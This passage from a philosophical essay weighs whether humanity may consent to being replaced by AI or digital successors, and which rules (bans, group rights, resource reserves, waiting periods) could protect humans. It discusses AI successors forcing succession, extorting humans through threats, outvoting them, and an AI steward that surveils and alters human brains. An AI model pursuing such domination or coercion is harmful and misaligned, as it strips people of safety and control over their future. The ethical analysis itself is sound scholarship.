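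One explanation, which Nebel credits to Scheffler, is that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) gives a psychological version, in which people become attached to the things that make up their lives. Breaking an attachment hurts, so there is a reason to favour an object somebody is attached to.

Both accounts give less reason to preserve humanity as people become less attached to it. A woman who agrees to end humanity may still be attached to it, just as people cry when they sell the family home, and her pain counts for something. But once she and everyone else are gone, no attachment remains. Goertzel's view that people should be free to keep what they love has the same consequence. Nebel objects that there is reason to save great works of art and ecosystems even if nobody appreciates them. If he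 is right, humanity's future could have value even if nobody cared about it.

His own explanation is that people have reason to preserve something when it is worth caring about for its own sake and continuing to exist is good for it. Bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for that ecosystem, even if a better one later grows somewhere else. A possible replacement, like an unconceived child, loses nothing by never existing, so only the thing that already exists can lose from the choice between them.

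If humanity is worth caring about in this way and going on is good for it, we have a powerful reason to refuse succession. The successors' happiness, however great, wouldn't count as a benefit to them that outweighs humanity's loss. But both conditions are controversial. Nebel is inclined to accept, without insisting, that inanimate things can have a good of their own, while Finneron-Burns doubts that anything benefits humanity as such. If only individuals have a good of their own, the principle protects only individuals, and each has concluded that leaving is better for her.

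It isn't always good for a thing to continue, either. Nebel suggests that it may be bad for a conversation to stop too soon but no better for it to go on past its natural end. Goertzel's "Tao of Speciecide" assumes that humanity could reach an end of that kind. It is hard to see how anyone would know that it had, because nobody gave humanity a purpose comparable to the idea people have of what they want to talk about in a conversation.

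### The reversal test

Perhaps people want to keep humanity only because they are used to it. This would be status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something because it is already the case. In experiments, people choose an option more often when they are told it is the current arrangement. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias called the reversal test. If someone opposes changing a quantity in one direction, the test is to ask whether she would welcome a change in the other. If she wouldn't, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be about right.

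Their main example is intelligence. Many people oppose technologies that would make humans cleverer, but hardly anyone would like humans to be less clever. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the ideal level. A critic can pass the test by pointing to the difficulty of changing or the risk of the unknown. Someone might think, for example, that the metric system is better but not worth the trouble of switching. If the critic can't explain her preference, Bostrom and Ord suspect bias.

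Applied to humanity, the test could use the joy of whoever lives on Earth, which was 5 for people and 9 for their successors. A woman who refuses to make way for beings at 9 would certainly also refuse to make way for beings at 3, so she needs to explain why 5 is the right level. She could answer that the change is irreversible and that nobody knows whether the successors would feel anything. Both are strong answers today, but they don't help with the imagined case, in which the successors really are joyful.

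Cohen's principle does give her an applicable answer, which is that both changes would destroy something valuable that exists. She needn't think 5 is ideal, and she might be delighted if the same people could live at 9. Nebel says that conservatism partly defends people who fail the test, but only partly, because other reasons may outweigh it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suspected that Cohen's principle was itself status quo bias. Nebel agrees that the principle supports the bias, but argues that the bias is then rational. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the charge altogether by proposing that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, whether or not people are used to it.

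Cohen's principle faces a harder test when the roles are swapped. Suppose an earlier human species had known we would replace it and had been able to prevent this. By Cohen's principle, it had a reason to do so, yet few of us wish it had. Similarly, if joyful successors already filled the Earth, hardly anyone would suggest replacing them with people.

A conservative can consistently say that each group has reason to keep itself. Nebel defends preferences that depend on where one starts, so it can be rational to prefer humans in a human world and successors in a successor world. Similarly, a man can have good reason to stay with his wife without believing that nobody better exists. But this kind of reason for keeping humanity doesn't show that a human world is better than the one that would follow. It applies to people who already exist, and in this case they have agreed to extinction.

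### Does it matter when humanity ends?

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the fitting response. He prefers this reason for keeping humanity going to the prospect of more happy people. Someone who loves a forest wants it to survive but needn't want it to cover the planet. Similarly, a humanity of a few million people might be enough, so the argument doesn't depend on Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people.

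Frick thinks humanity has final value as a species that can reason, speak, respond to moral considerations, make art and do science. Successors could do all of this, and probably better. A good succession would preserve humanity's final value if that value lies in the abilities themselves, but not if it lies in the particular species that has them, just as a wise and affectionate stranger could not replace someone's mother. In the second case, Frick's argument depends on something like Cohen's.

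James Lenman doubted that even a valuable species needs to last. Humanity will die out sooner or later, and in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) he argued that from a timeless, impersonal point of view it is hard to see why later would be better, especially if it doesn't matter how many people there are. Whether humanity lasts 400,000 years or 4 million, it will have existed, with its languages and its music. Lenman also denied that human history has a natural narrative shape that an early ending would ruin.

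A woman's death at 30 is worse than her death at 80, although she has lived either way, because it is worse *for her*. The same reasoning applies to humanity only if humanity has a good of its own, which is the disputed part of Nebel's view.

Lenman thinks people have reasons to care about when extinction comes, but only from the standpoint of a particular generation, with its own children and hopes. A generation can lose those reasons. If everyone now alive has calmly stopped wanting grandchildren, Lenman's view gives no grounds for criticising them.

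However, his argument doesn't favour an early handover. If the date of extinction makes no difference from a timeless point of view, neither does a thousand-year delay to the successors' era. A successionist could reply that a delay means fewer happy successor lives, but if the number of lives matters, so do the human lives that the handover prevents.

### Projects that need someone later

Scheffler gave the best-known account of those hopes in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life, but that a disaster will destroy all human life 30 days after they die. He also imagines a world in which everyone has become infertile, which is closer to the childless route. He thinks many human projects would lose their value in either case. For example, a researcher has less reason to look for a cancer cure that will take 60 years to develop if nobody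 will be left to treat.

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* explains Scheffler's thesis that the value of what people do depends on their place in a continuing chain of generations. Scheffler calls this chain the collective afterlife, but he doesn't mean heaven. A pill that made people believe in future generations wouldn't be a substitute for them, because people want those generations to exist.

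Danaher accepts the thesis but doubts that our successors must be human. He proposes artificial offspring, who would perceive the world much as people do, share many human values and pursue similar plans. They would also be sturdier than people and much less prone to disease, and so more likely to survive. He therefore argues that creating them would make our lives more meaningful, which gives people who want meaningful lives a reason to do it. He doesn't claim that we have an overriding duty to create them.

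If Danaher is right, replacing humans with suitable successors would leave most human projects intact. But the argument supports adding artificial offspring more strongly than replacing human ones. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of surviving the next thousand years and artificial offspring independently have a 90% chance. The chance that at least one of them survives is then 98%, compared with 90% if artificial offspring replace human ones.

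Sturdiness also creates a difficulty, because successors who can't get cancer have no use for the researcher's cure. The more joyful and capable they are, the less they would need from us and the fewer of our projects they would have reason to continue. They could still read our novels, though perhaps only out of historical interest. Danaher asks for successors with interests similar to ours, but the most joyful and growing successors might not have such interests.

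Neither Scheffler nor Danaher gives a reason to prohibit a freely chosen extinction. Scheffler describes a loss that someone could understand and still accept. She might finish her own work first, or care mostly about things that don't depend on humanity's future, such as a good dinner with old friends. But anyone trying to persuade her to end humanity should tell her that her own life may lose some of its point.

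### Which side are you on?

Bernard Williams thought it was a mistake to look for a neutral standpoint. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death, he argued that the universe has no point of view from which human beings, or anything else, could be important or unimportant. People who prefer human beings are therefore not missing something that a cosmic observer would see. This is a good reply to Sutton, who recommended the point of view of the universe as a reason to welcome succession.

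Williams also denied that favouring humans is like racism. People often give "she's a human being" as a complete reason for helping someone, but he thought racists rarely offer skin colour alone and usually invent a further reason. He then imagined wise and fair-minded aliens visiting Earth and concluding that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that a person who understood their reasoning, and so might be tempted to help them, would do better to ask which side she was on.

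Williams's aliens remove people who would resist, so their victims know who their enemy is. In consensual extinction, nobody is attacking. Loyalty to humanity doesn't forbid extinction if everyone has agreed to it, because nobody is being betrayed. Williams did warn, though, that people who try to justify humanity to some higher authority will either deceive themselves or end up despising themselves. Anyone who agrees to extinction because they think humans don't deserve the Earth should take that warning seriously, but it has much less force against someone who agrees out of fondness for the successors.

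Julian Savulescu answered Williams in a 2009 essay on enhanced beings, subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" He argued that membership of a species can't matter morally in the way Williams claims, any more than membership of a race can. In his view, people matter because of their abilities, above all the ability to act for good reasons, including moral ones. Enhanced beings could have these abilities too, perhaps to a higher degree.

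Savulescu seems right that successors who can suffer and reason would count morally as much as we do. Torturing them would be as bad as torturing us, and Williams's question about which side we are on would not excuse it. But they could count fully without being entitled to replace us, just as other people's children count fully even though parents favour their own. On Savulescu's argument, people must treat successors decently but may still prefer human descendants.

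### Saving what was good about people

Lavazza and Vilaça want artificial successors only as insurance against disaster. They hold that humanity's value is absolute. If so, no gain in joy can outweigh it, and their view comes closest of all these to forbidding extinction. But they write about catastrophe and offer no argument specific to people who choose extinction.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how much of that value such successors would preserve. He thinks Lavazza and Vilaça allow that the successors might continue people's memories and intentions without being conscious. On some theories of identity, people could then survive as machines that feel nothing. Surviving this way might even be good for them, if knowledge, achievement or fulfilled desires are good even when no one experiences them.

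Erler finds this hard to accept. He asks how many of us would want extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished the novel we had started. He also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, making great advances in every field with no one aware of them. He doubts that such a world would have much value. It could keep growing indefinitely in Goertzel's sense, but it would contain no joy.

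Erler sees extinction very differently if the successors are conscious. He calls it "benign" if humanity disappears but its individual members survive in another form, as they might by uploading. The human body would still be lost, along with whatever depends on it, such as childhood and old age. People who have always wanted to be rid of these may not consider that a loss.

### Counting connections

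Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to measure what an exchange of this kind would lose. He thinks the usual ways of adding up welfare go wrong because they count every being's well-being equally, whether or not it has anything to do with us. On his view an agent should multiply the well-being of each being by its connectedness, which is the share of the agent's own "pattern" that the being carries. A pattern consists of things such as memories, relationships, values and projects. A community can have one too, made up of its shared history, laws and habits of trust. The quantity to maximise is

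*S* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + …

where *w* is a being's well-being and *c* is its connectedness. When several beings carry the same piece of information, they divide the credit for it equally. Hendrycks compares this to a warehouse that holds the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 of them loses very little, but shredding the last one loses the play.

Suppose Ruth and Karl are the only humans, and their pattern contains 100 units of information. Ruth alone carries 40 of them, Karl alone carries another 40, and they share the remaining 20, which include their language. Each gets credit for 40 units plus half of the shared 20, so each has a connectedness of 50 out of 100, or 0.5. If both have a well-being of 5, their connected well-being is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.

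Now a thousand successors with a well-being of 9 replace them. If the successors are strangers who know only the 20 shared units, their combined connectedness is 0.2 and their connected well-being is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A million such strangers would also score 1.8, because the same 0.2 of connectedness would be divided among more of them.

| What happens | Total well-being | Share of the pattern that survives | Connected well-being |
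|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Karl stay | 10 | 100% | 5 |
| 1,000 strangers replace them | 9,000 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 successors who have learned 80 units replace them | 9,000 | 80% | 7.2 |
| 998 strangers join them | 8,992 | 100% | 5.8 |

Hendrycks's measure explains why rapid replacement looks like a loss even when total well-being rises 900-fold. Under Goertzel's rule, the last ten people on Earth were the easiest to push aside, but this measure gives each remaining person more weight as others leave, unless uploads or successors carry the same memories. A memory that ten people share counts ten times as much in each of them as one that a hundred people share.

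But the measure can favour succession. In the example, successors at 9 score higher than Ruth and Karl if they carry more than about 56% of the pattern, and perfect uploads would score 9. Hendrycks wants people to bring AIs into human society slowly, through shared work and long friendships, and says he isn't proposing to replace embodied human life. Yet the more successfully people integrated AIs in this way, the less his formula would count against leaving everything to the AIs.

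The formula also doesn't protect people from very happy strangers. Hendrycks shows that adding a vast population of barely happy strangers to a flourishing society lowers connected well-being, because some of the credit for what everyone shares shifts to the strangers. The proof assumes that the newcomers are worse off than the people already there. If they are better off, the same arithmetic favours them, which is why the last row of the table shows a gain. Conklin's superbeneficiaries, with ten times the joy of Ruth and Karl, would score 0.2 × 50 = 10 after replacing them, twice what Ruth and Karl score by staying.

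Similar trades arise in close relationships. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates for a typical person, an only child has a connectedness of 0.085 and a devoted AI companion, if it is sentient, has 0.070. A child with a score of 5 then contributes about 0.43, less than the 0.63 from a companion with a score of 9. He warns that the estimates rest on informed guesses, but few parents would accept this ranking even if better data confirmed it. This suggests that the formula leaves out part of what people value in their children.

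Human descendants also lose connectedness over time, since each generation passes on only part of what it received. Hendrycks welcomes this because it keeps trillions of imaginary people in the far future from outweighing people alive today. Under his formula, we also have a strong reason to care whether humanity lasts another century but a very weak one to care whether it lasts another million years.

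Consent has no separate role in the formula. For Hendrycks, consequences determine which acts are right, so an exchange that lowered connected well-being would be a mistake even if everyone agreed to it. The formula has no veto to block such an exchange, but in an appendix he offers a variant that counts the destruction of an irreplaceable person as an infinite loss, which he likens to an absolute right. The variant would forbid the successors from destroying Ruth however much everyone else gained, and apparently even if she had asked them to, but it would not forbid her from deciding against children.

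## What rule would protect humanity as a group, and at what cost?

A rule against destroying any person still leaves everyone free to have no children, so humanity could end without anyone breaking the rule. Someone who thinks humanity should continue even if its members choose otherwise needs a rule that also protects the group.

A rule that protects humanity as a group has to deal with three cases. The first is forced succession. The second is tipping, in which people leave only because others have. The third is sincere unanimity, in which every person alive has studied the question for years and wants humanity to end. Sincere unanimity is by far the least likely, so a rule that fails only in that case could still be worth having.

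### A ban on leaving

Human Preservationism, which Goertzel describes but does not hold, forbids people to leave humanity, so by definition it would stop them even if everyone sincerely agreed to leave. The sacrifice it requires depends on how many people it has to hold back and how they planned to leave.

About 40,000 people would be enough for the species to survive, even on the highest estimate, so a government could let 199,999 of every 200,000 people upload and choose by lottery who stays. The descendants of those who stayed would have to stay too. If a generation is thirty years, a 10-million-year ban would apply to more than 13 billion people in total, more than are alive today. People who were happy to stay would lose nothing, but in this case nobody is happy to stay at the start.

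A ban on uploading would be fairly easy to enforce, because nobody can upload without a machine and someone to run it. Childlessness is much harder to ban. Payments might persuade undecided couples, but a government would have to force those who had firmly decided against children to become parents. In 1966 Romania's government banned abortion for most women and made contraceptives hard to get. Births almost doubled the following year, then fell back as people found ways around the law, even though many of those couples had wanted at least one child. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions before the regime collapsed in 1989.

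Successors could spare women this by growing children in artificial wombs from stored eggs and sperm, but the donors would still become parents against their will. The children would bear most of the burden, because machines would raise them to continue a species whose last adults had all wanted it to end, and would then forbid them to leave it.

The enforcers would have to be machines, since every police officer and judge would want to leave too. Goertzel's essay gives some idea of what this might involve, though he was writing about preventing dangerous technology. He imagines an AI steward that searches surveillance data for people plotting against the established order, perhaps scans human brains worldwide, and in extreme cases alters the brains of rebellious researchers. He finds this unappealing but thinks it may be the best option. A similar regime would keep humanity in existence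 by having a machine overrule every human being. Even someone who agrees with Jonas that humanity has no right to suicide could doubt that anything should have that much power.

The ban is also a poor defence against forced succession. If only the survival of the human race matters, successors would be allowed to kill all but 40,000 people and take whatever the survivors don't need. Supporters of the ban would therefore still need the individual-choice principle to protect people who want to stay, even though the ban overrides that principle for people who want to go.

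### A fourth value

A milder fix is to add preservation as a fourth value alongside joy, growth and choice, as the reviewer Philip Sutton wanted. On the earlier scores, with equal weights, consensual succession had 26 points, forced succession 20 and continuation 17. Suppose continuation gets 9 for preserving what exists, and either kind of succession gets 2 because the successors keep the libraries. Continuation then has 26 points, which puts it ahead of forced succession at 22 but still behind consensual succession at 28.

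If preservation weighs *n* times as much as each of the other values, continuation beats consensual succession when 17 + 9*n* is greater than 26 + 2*n*, so *n* must be above about 1.3. If later successors had twice as much joy and growth, *n* would have to be above about 3.9. Any fixed weight on preservation fails against sufficiently happy successors, as a fixed weight on choice does. Cohen's conservatism has the same weakness, because he allowed other reasons to outweigh it.

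Goertzel would choose growth over Sutton's Nostalgia in a "full" universe, but he doubts the universe will ever be full, because growth may keep opening up new room. Yet if successors began with a billionth of the resources within reach and doubled their use every century, they would be using all of them after about 3,000 years. From then on, every human town would be in the way of something they wanted to build, and Goertzel's preference for growth would favour building it.

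Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that any short list of values will have gaps like this. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where he developed the idea, defines it as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. This means that even the shortest computer program that could fully describe them would be long, so nobody can compress what people care about into a few rules. A related thesis, the fragility of value, holds that losing even a small part of those rules could lead to a future most of us would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. For example, a future that kept every human value except novelty might consist of people reliving one perfect experience forever.

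Goertzel's 2004 essay fits this pattern quite well. He started with joy and added growth, then choice, to close gaps, but the three together still allow consensual extinction. A rule of preservation would also leave gaps. It would protect prisons and diseases as much as languages, and a museum might satisfy it. We could add that humans must be alive, then that they must be free, then that they must run their own affairs. With enough additions, the list would resemble the "humaneness" that Goertzel thought too complicated to survive in a mind that rewrites itself. If he and Yudkowsky are both right, a list short enough to last will leave out something important.

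The complexity of value is still a weak argument for keeping humans in particular. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. Goertzel's scheme covers much of this, since joy requires consciousness, growth rules out endless repetition, and he expects compassion to follow from the rest of the scheme. Successors could have these things too, and Yudkowsky adds that we might even want to be friends with aliens who had independently evolved just these few.

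It is also unclear whether gaps in Goertzel's three-item list are the problem when everyone sincerely agrees to end humanity. These people have all the human values, including the ones nobody has managed to write down, and have used them to reach their decision. A critic could say that they applied their values badly, or that humanity ought to continue whatever human values recommend. Adding more items to the list would not address either objection.

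### A right that belongs to humanity

Perhaps humanity has a right to continue that its members can't give up one at a time. This would be a group right, which belongs to the group itself rather than to each member separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of a nation's right to govern itself. That right can't be the sum of each citizen's right to run her own life, because no citizen has a right to run the lives of the others. Similarly, if humanity has a right to continue, 8 billion people could each give up the rights over their own bodies without giving up that right.

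Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of how such rights could arise from the interests of individuals. On his view, a group has a right when three conditions hold:

1. People's interests justify placing a duty on somebody.
2. They have those interests as members of the group, and the interests are in a public good, one that is available to all of them and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest.
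3. No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

For example, one pedestrian's safety doesn't oblige a city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all its pedestrians might.

Humanity's future is a public good of this kind. Suppose that a duty not to endanger it would burden AI companies by 1,000 points, and that each person's interest in it is worth a thousandth of a point. A million interested people would be enough to justify the duty, and 8 billion far more than enough. But the right weakens as people leave, because for Raz a group right's existence and strength depend partly on how many members the group has. The ten hold-outs in their valley need the right more than ever, but their interests add up to only a hundredth of a point, so on this account they have lost it.

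A jointly held right also can't bind the people who hold it. Adina Preda explains in *Group rights and shared interests* that if a group's members jointly held a right against those same members, each would hold a right against herself, which makes no sense. If humanity's rights are jointly held, then, it could have rights against successors but not against human beings.

Even a right against outsiders could protect humanity considerably. Uploading requires somebody to run the machine, and ceding resources requires somebody to accept them. If the successors do both, humanity's right could oblige them to refuse until people have decided together. This would stop tipping by either route without placing a duty on any human, although people who wanted to leave would have to wait. It would not stop people from having no children, since that requires no help from successors. If everyone wanted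 humanity to end, they could jointly release the successors from their duty.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends the rights of cultural minorities. He supports protecting groups against outsiders but is reluctant to let them restrict their own members. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998), he shows why individual rights may not be enough. A state can leave a national minority powerless without violating any member's civil or political rights. It can settle other people in the minority's territory, redraw internal boundaries or reduce local powers, and choose which languages to use in public life.

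Humans could become a minority of this kind. If 9 million successors with voting rights moved to a region of a million people, the humans there would have only 10% of the votes, even though each person could still vote. They would be better protected if they governed their own territory, controlled who settled there and kept a human language in its courts. These protections are good defences against being crowded out by successors, but they don't prevent people from deciding to leave.

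Humanity could bind all its members only if it had a moral standing separate from theirs. Peter French thinks some groups have this, such as companies with offices and decision procedures, but that a mere collection of people, such as a queue at a bus stop, does not. Humanity is organised more like the queue. Dwight Newman's easier test is whether a group remains the same group as its members come and go, which humanity clearly does. But he also thinks a group may make claims on its members only if those claims serve their interests overall. That would be hard to show for a claim that required 8 billion people to keep humanity going after they had all carefully decided to let it end.

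A world parliament could make humanity more like a company, able to make decisions and insist on its right to continue. But humanity could then also vote to waive that right.

Forcing people to stay might not even preserve what was valuable. Denise Réaume calls some goods "participatory", meaning a person can enjoy them only if others do too, as with friendship or a team game. Some of these goods exist only when people take part willingly, so a farmer who wanted neighbours might get little comfort from people whom the law forced to stay. Réaume also doesn't think that a right to such a good entitles a group to make people take part.

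The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as puzzling who would have the duties if all of humanity held a right as a single entity. Successor minds could have them if they threatened people or offered them a way out. If nobody outside humanity is involved, only its members could have duties to it, and Raz's account gives them no such duty.

### A small share of a very large economy

Successors might have so much that they could easily leave people enough to flourish. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources between humans and digital minds that benefit from resources far more than humans do: humans get everything, the digital minds get everything, or the digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the third option should be about 99.99% as good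 as giving everything to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer.

How well people do under the split depends heavily on when they accept it. The world economy now produces roughly $14,000 a year per person, and 0.01% of that is $1.40. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be worth $1.4 million a year to each of 8 billion people. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold for a 0.01% share to match what people have today, which would take about 158 years at 6% a year. So people would be wise to give up their larger share only as fast as the economy grows.

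By Goertzel's standard, this reserve lowers the total for consensual succession from 26 to 25.9991, about a hundredth of the reduction a 1% reserve would cause.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, considers dividing resources between moral views in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with fairly ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into their kind of utopia, while total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, took every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly the best future they could imagine. Forethought recommends setting aside at least a small fraction of resources for views this easy to satisfy. The wish for humanity to continue is one of them, since it requires only one planet. People who care about the Earth in particular could also trade with successors who don't mind where they live.

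Such bargains have much less to offer two groups that both want as many resources as possible. A majority could ban something only a minority values. Forethought also worries about threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Successors could extort most of the human reserve in the same way by threatening to harm people. The terms of any bargain also depend on who has power and what happens if the parties fail to agree, so people would probably get better terms before handing over control than afterwards.

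Shulman and Bostrom think a fair division would be harder to maintain than to describe. If digital minds started out as numerous as humans and doubled every month, they would outnumber humans by about 1,000 to 1 after ten months. A basic income shared equally among everyone might soon fall below what a human needs to live on, and if everyone had a vote, the digital minds could rewrite property law. Society could limit copying or make copies share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would probably accept such rules for people if they could duplicate themselves.

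Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and will design later minds to want it too. Many people would object to engineering children's preferences this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a machine has no natural preferences for its makers to leave alone, so the makers have to choose some. They add that the machine might hold this preference without any inner conflict. The proposal is still awkward, because we would reject people's agreement to extinction if successors had engineered it. However, the digital minds would be giving up a ten-thousandth of the world's resources, while the humans would be giving up everything.

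The reserve could also help with tipping, provided that the people who stay live near one another. If 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, remained but were scattered across the world, most of them would have no school or hospital nearby. If they all lived in one country, they could easily run schools and hospitals.

But if everyone leaves, the reserve has no inhabitants, and nobody holds the moral view it was meant to satisfy. A trustee could look after the land and a store of eggs and sperm in case any uploads wanted to return in new bodies. If none ever did, the trustee would eventually have to give up the land or create new humans whom nobody had asked for. By creating them, the trustee would be enforcing Human Preservationism.

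### Waiting, voting and asking again

Procedures leave the decision to people but are meant to stop them from making it by mistake. Goertzel's Cautious Developmentalism, which combines very slow research with an AI steward, is an ambitious example. In its most extreme form, the present generation only starts the cautious policy and leaves the choice to later ones. Any move towards the Transcension would need the agreement of both the steward and the vast majority of people. Goertzel thinks people could live very well in the meantime, perhaps in small city-states that each suited a different way of life. He also warns that a power bloc pursuing its own interests will probably build the steward.

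Asking people more than once is a simpler safeguard. Suppose each person has a one in ten chance of agreeing to upload on any given day because of a passing mood, and that moods years apart are unrelated. If a clinic requires three agreements several years apart, only one person in a thousand will upload by mistake. The calculation fails if the same persuader talks to people before each agreement, because the three mistakes are then no longer independent.

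About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait could mean that 600 million people die who might have uploaded. An exception for the dying would help many of them, but it would give people who are already frightened and ill the least time to decide.

A pause could prevent tipping. In the earlier example, if the successors stop accepting people once 30% have left, staying is still worth 7 points and leaving 6, so nobody has to leave just because others have. People could then vote on whether to let more leave. In the dilemma, where each person gains by leaving whatever the others do, a pause would only delay the outcome. A binding vote at the start would work better, because everyone would prefer the 10 points they get if all stay to the 2 they get if all leave.

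A supermajority rule makes such votes harder to win, but it doesn't always protect freedom. If 90% must agree before anyone may leave, then 11% of the population can stop the other 89% from leaving. If 90% do agree, they still have no right to make the remaining 800 million people leave too. It would be fairer to use the vote only to decide when people may start leaving, and to guarantee land, water, schools and medical care to everyone who stays.

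Keeping decisions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that the other safeguards fail to prevent. People could lease their land to successors for thirty years instead of giving it away, and the successors could promise a new body to any upload who wanted one. People who chose not to have children could store eggs and sperm. None of this would help much if the successors could later break their promises without consequence.

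All these safeguards work by distinguishing a settled wish for extinction from one that is passing, mistaken or held by only some people. If everyone is well informed and the wish is settled, people will agree each of the three times they are asked, years apart, and the vote will be unanimous. Nobody will want to use the leases or the stored eggs to return. A procedure could still be designed to reject every request or require another confirmation forever, but it would then amount to a ban.

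Leaving the choice to later generations wouldn't avoid this either, because people who want humanity to end may decide to have no children. The next generation can confirm the decision only if the present one has children. A waiting period for childlessness also wouldn't make sense, since couples who wait long enough become too old to have children.

### What each repair would stop

The table assumes that the successors obey the rule, or that somebody can make them. If neither is true, none of these repairs prevents forced succession.

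| Repair | Forced succession | Unwanted tipping | Sincere unanimity | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preservationism | Saves the species but not each person | Blocks it | Blocks it, if someone can compel births | People who want to leave or have no children, and children born under the ban |
| Preservation as a fourth value | Blocks it in the example, at equal weights | Only with a large enough weight | Only with a large enough weight | Successors who get fewer resources |
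| Group right against outsiders | Blocks it | Blocks uploading and ceding, but not childlessness | Doesn't block it, because the holders can waive the right | Successors, and people who must wait to leave |
| Group right against members | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it, if humanity has a standing of its own | The same people as under the ban |
| Reserved share | Leaves people enough to live well | Helps if those who stay live together | Doesn't block it | Digital minds, slightly |
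| Procedures | Block it, because people must agree | Block it for uploading and ceding | Don't block it | People who die waiting, and those whom others outvote |

People could combine a right against outsiders, a reserve and a good set of procedures, and humanity would then need few refusals to continue. If one person in 200,000 stayed, there would be 40,000 people. With four surviving children per couple, each generation would be twice the size of the last, so the population would not shrink as long as no more than half of each generation left. But the refusals would have to continue, because the successors could make the same offer to every generation.
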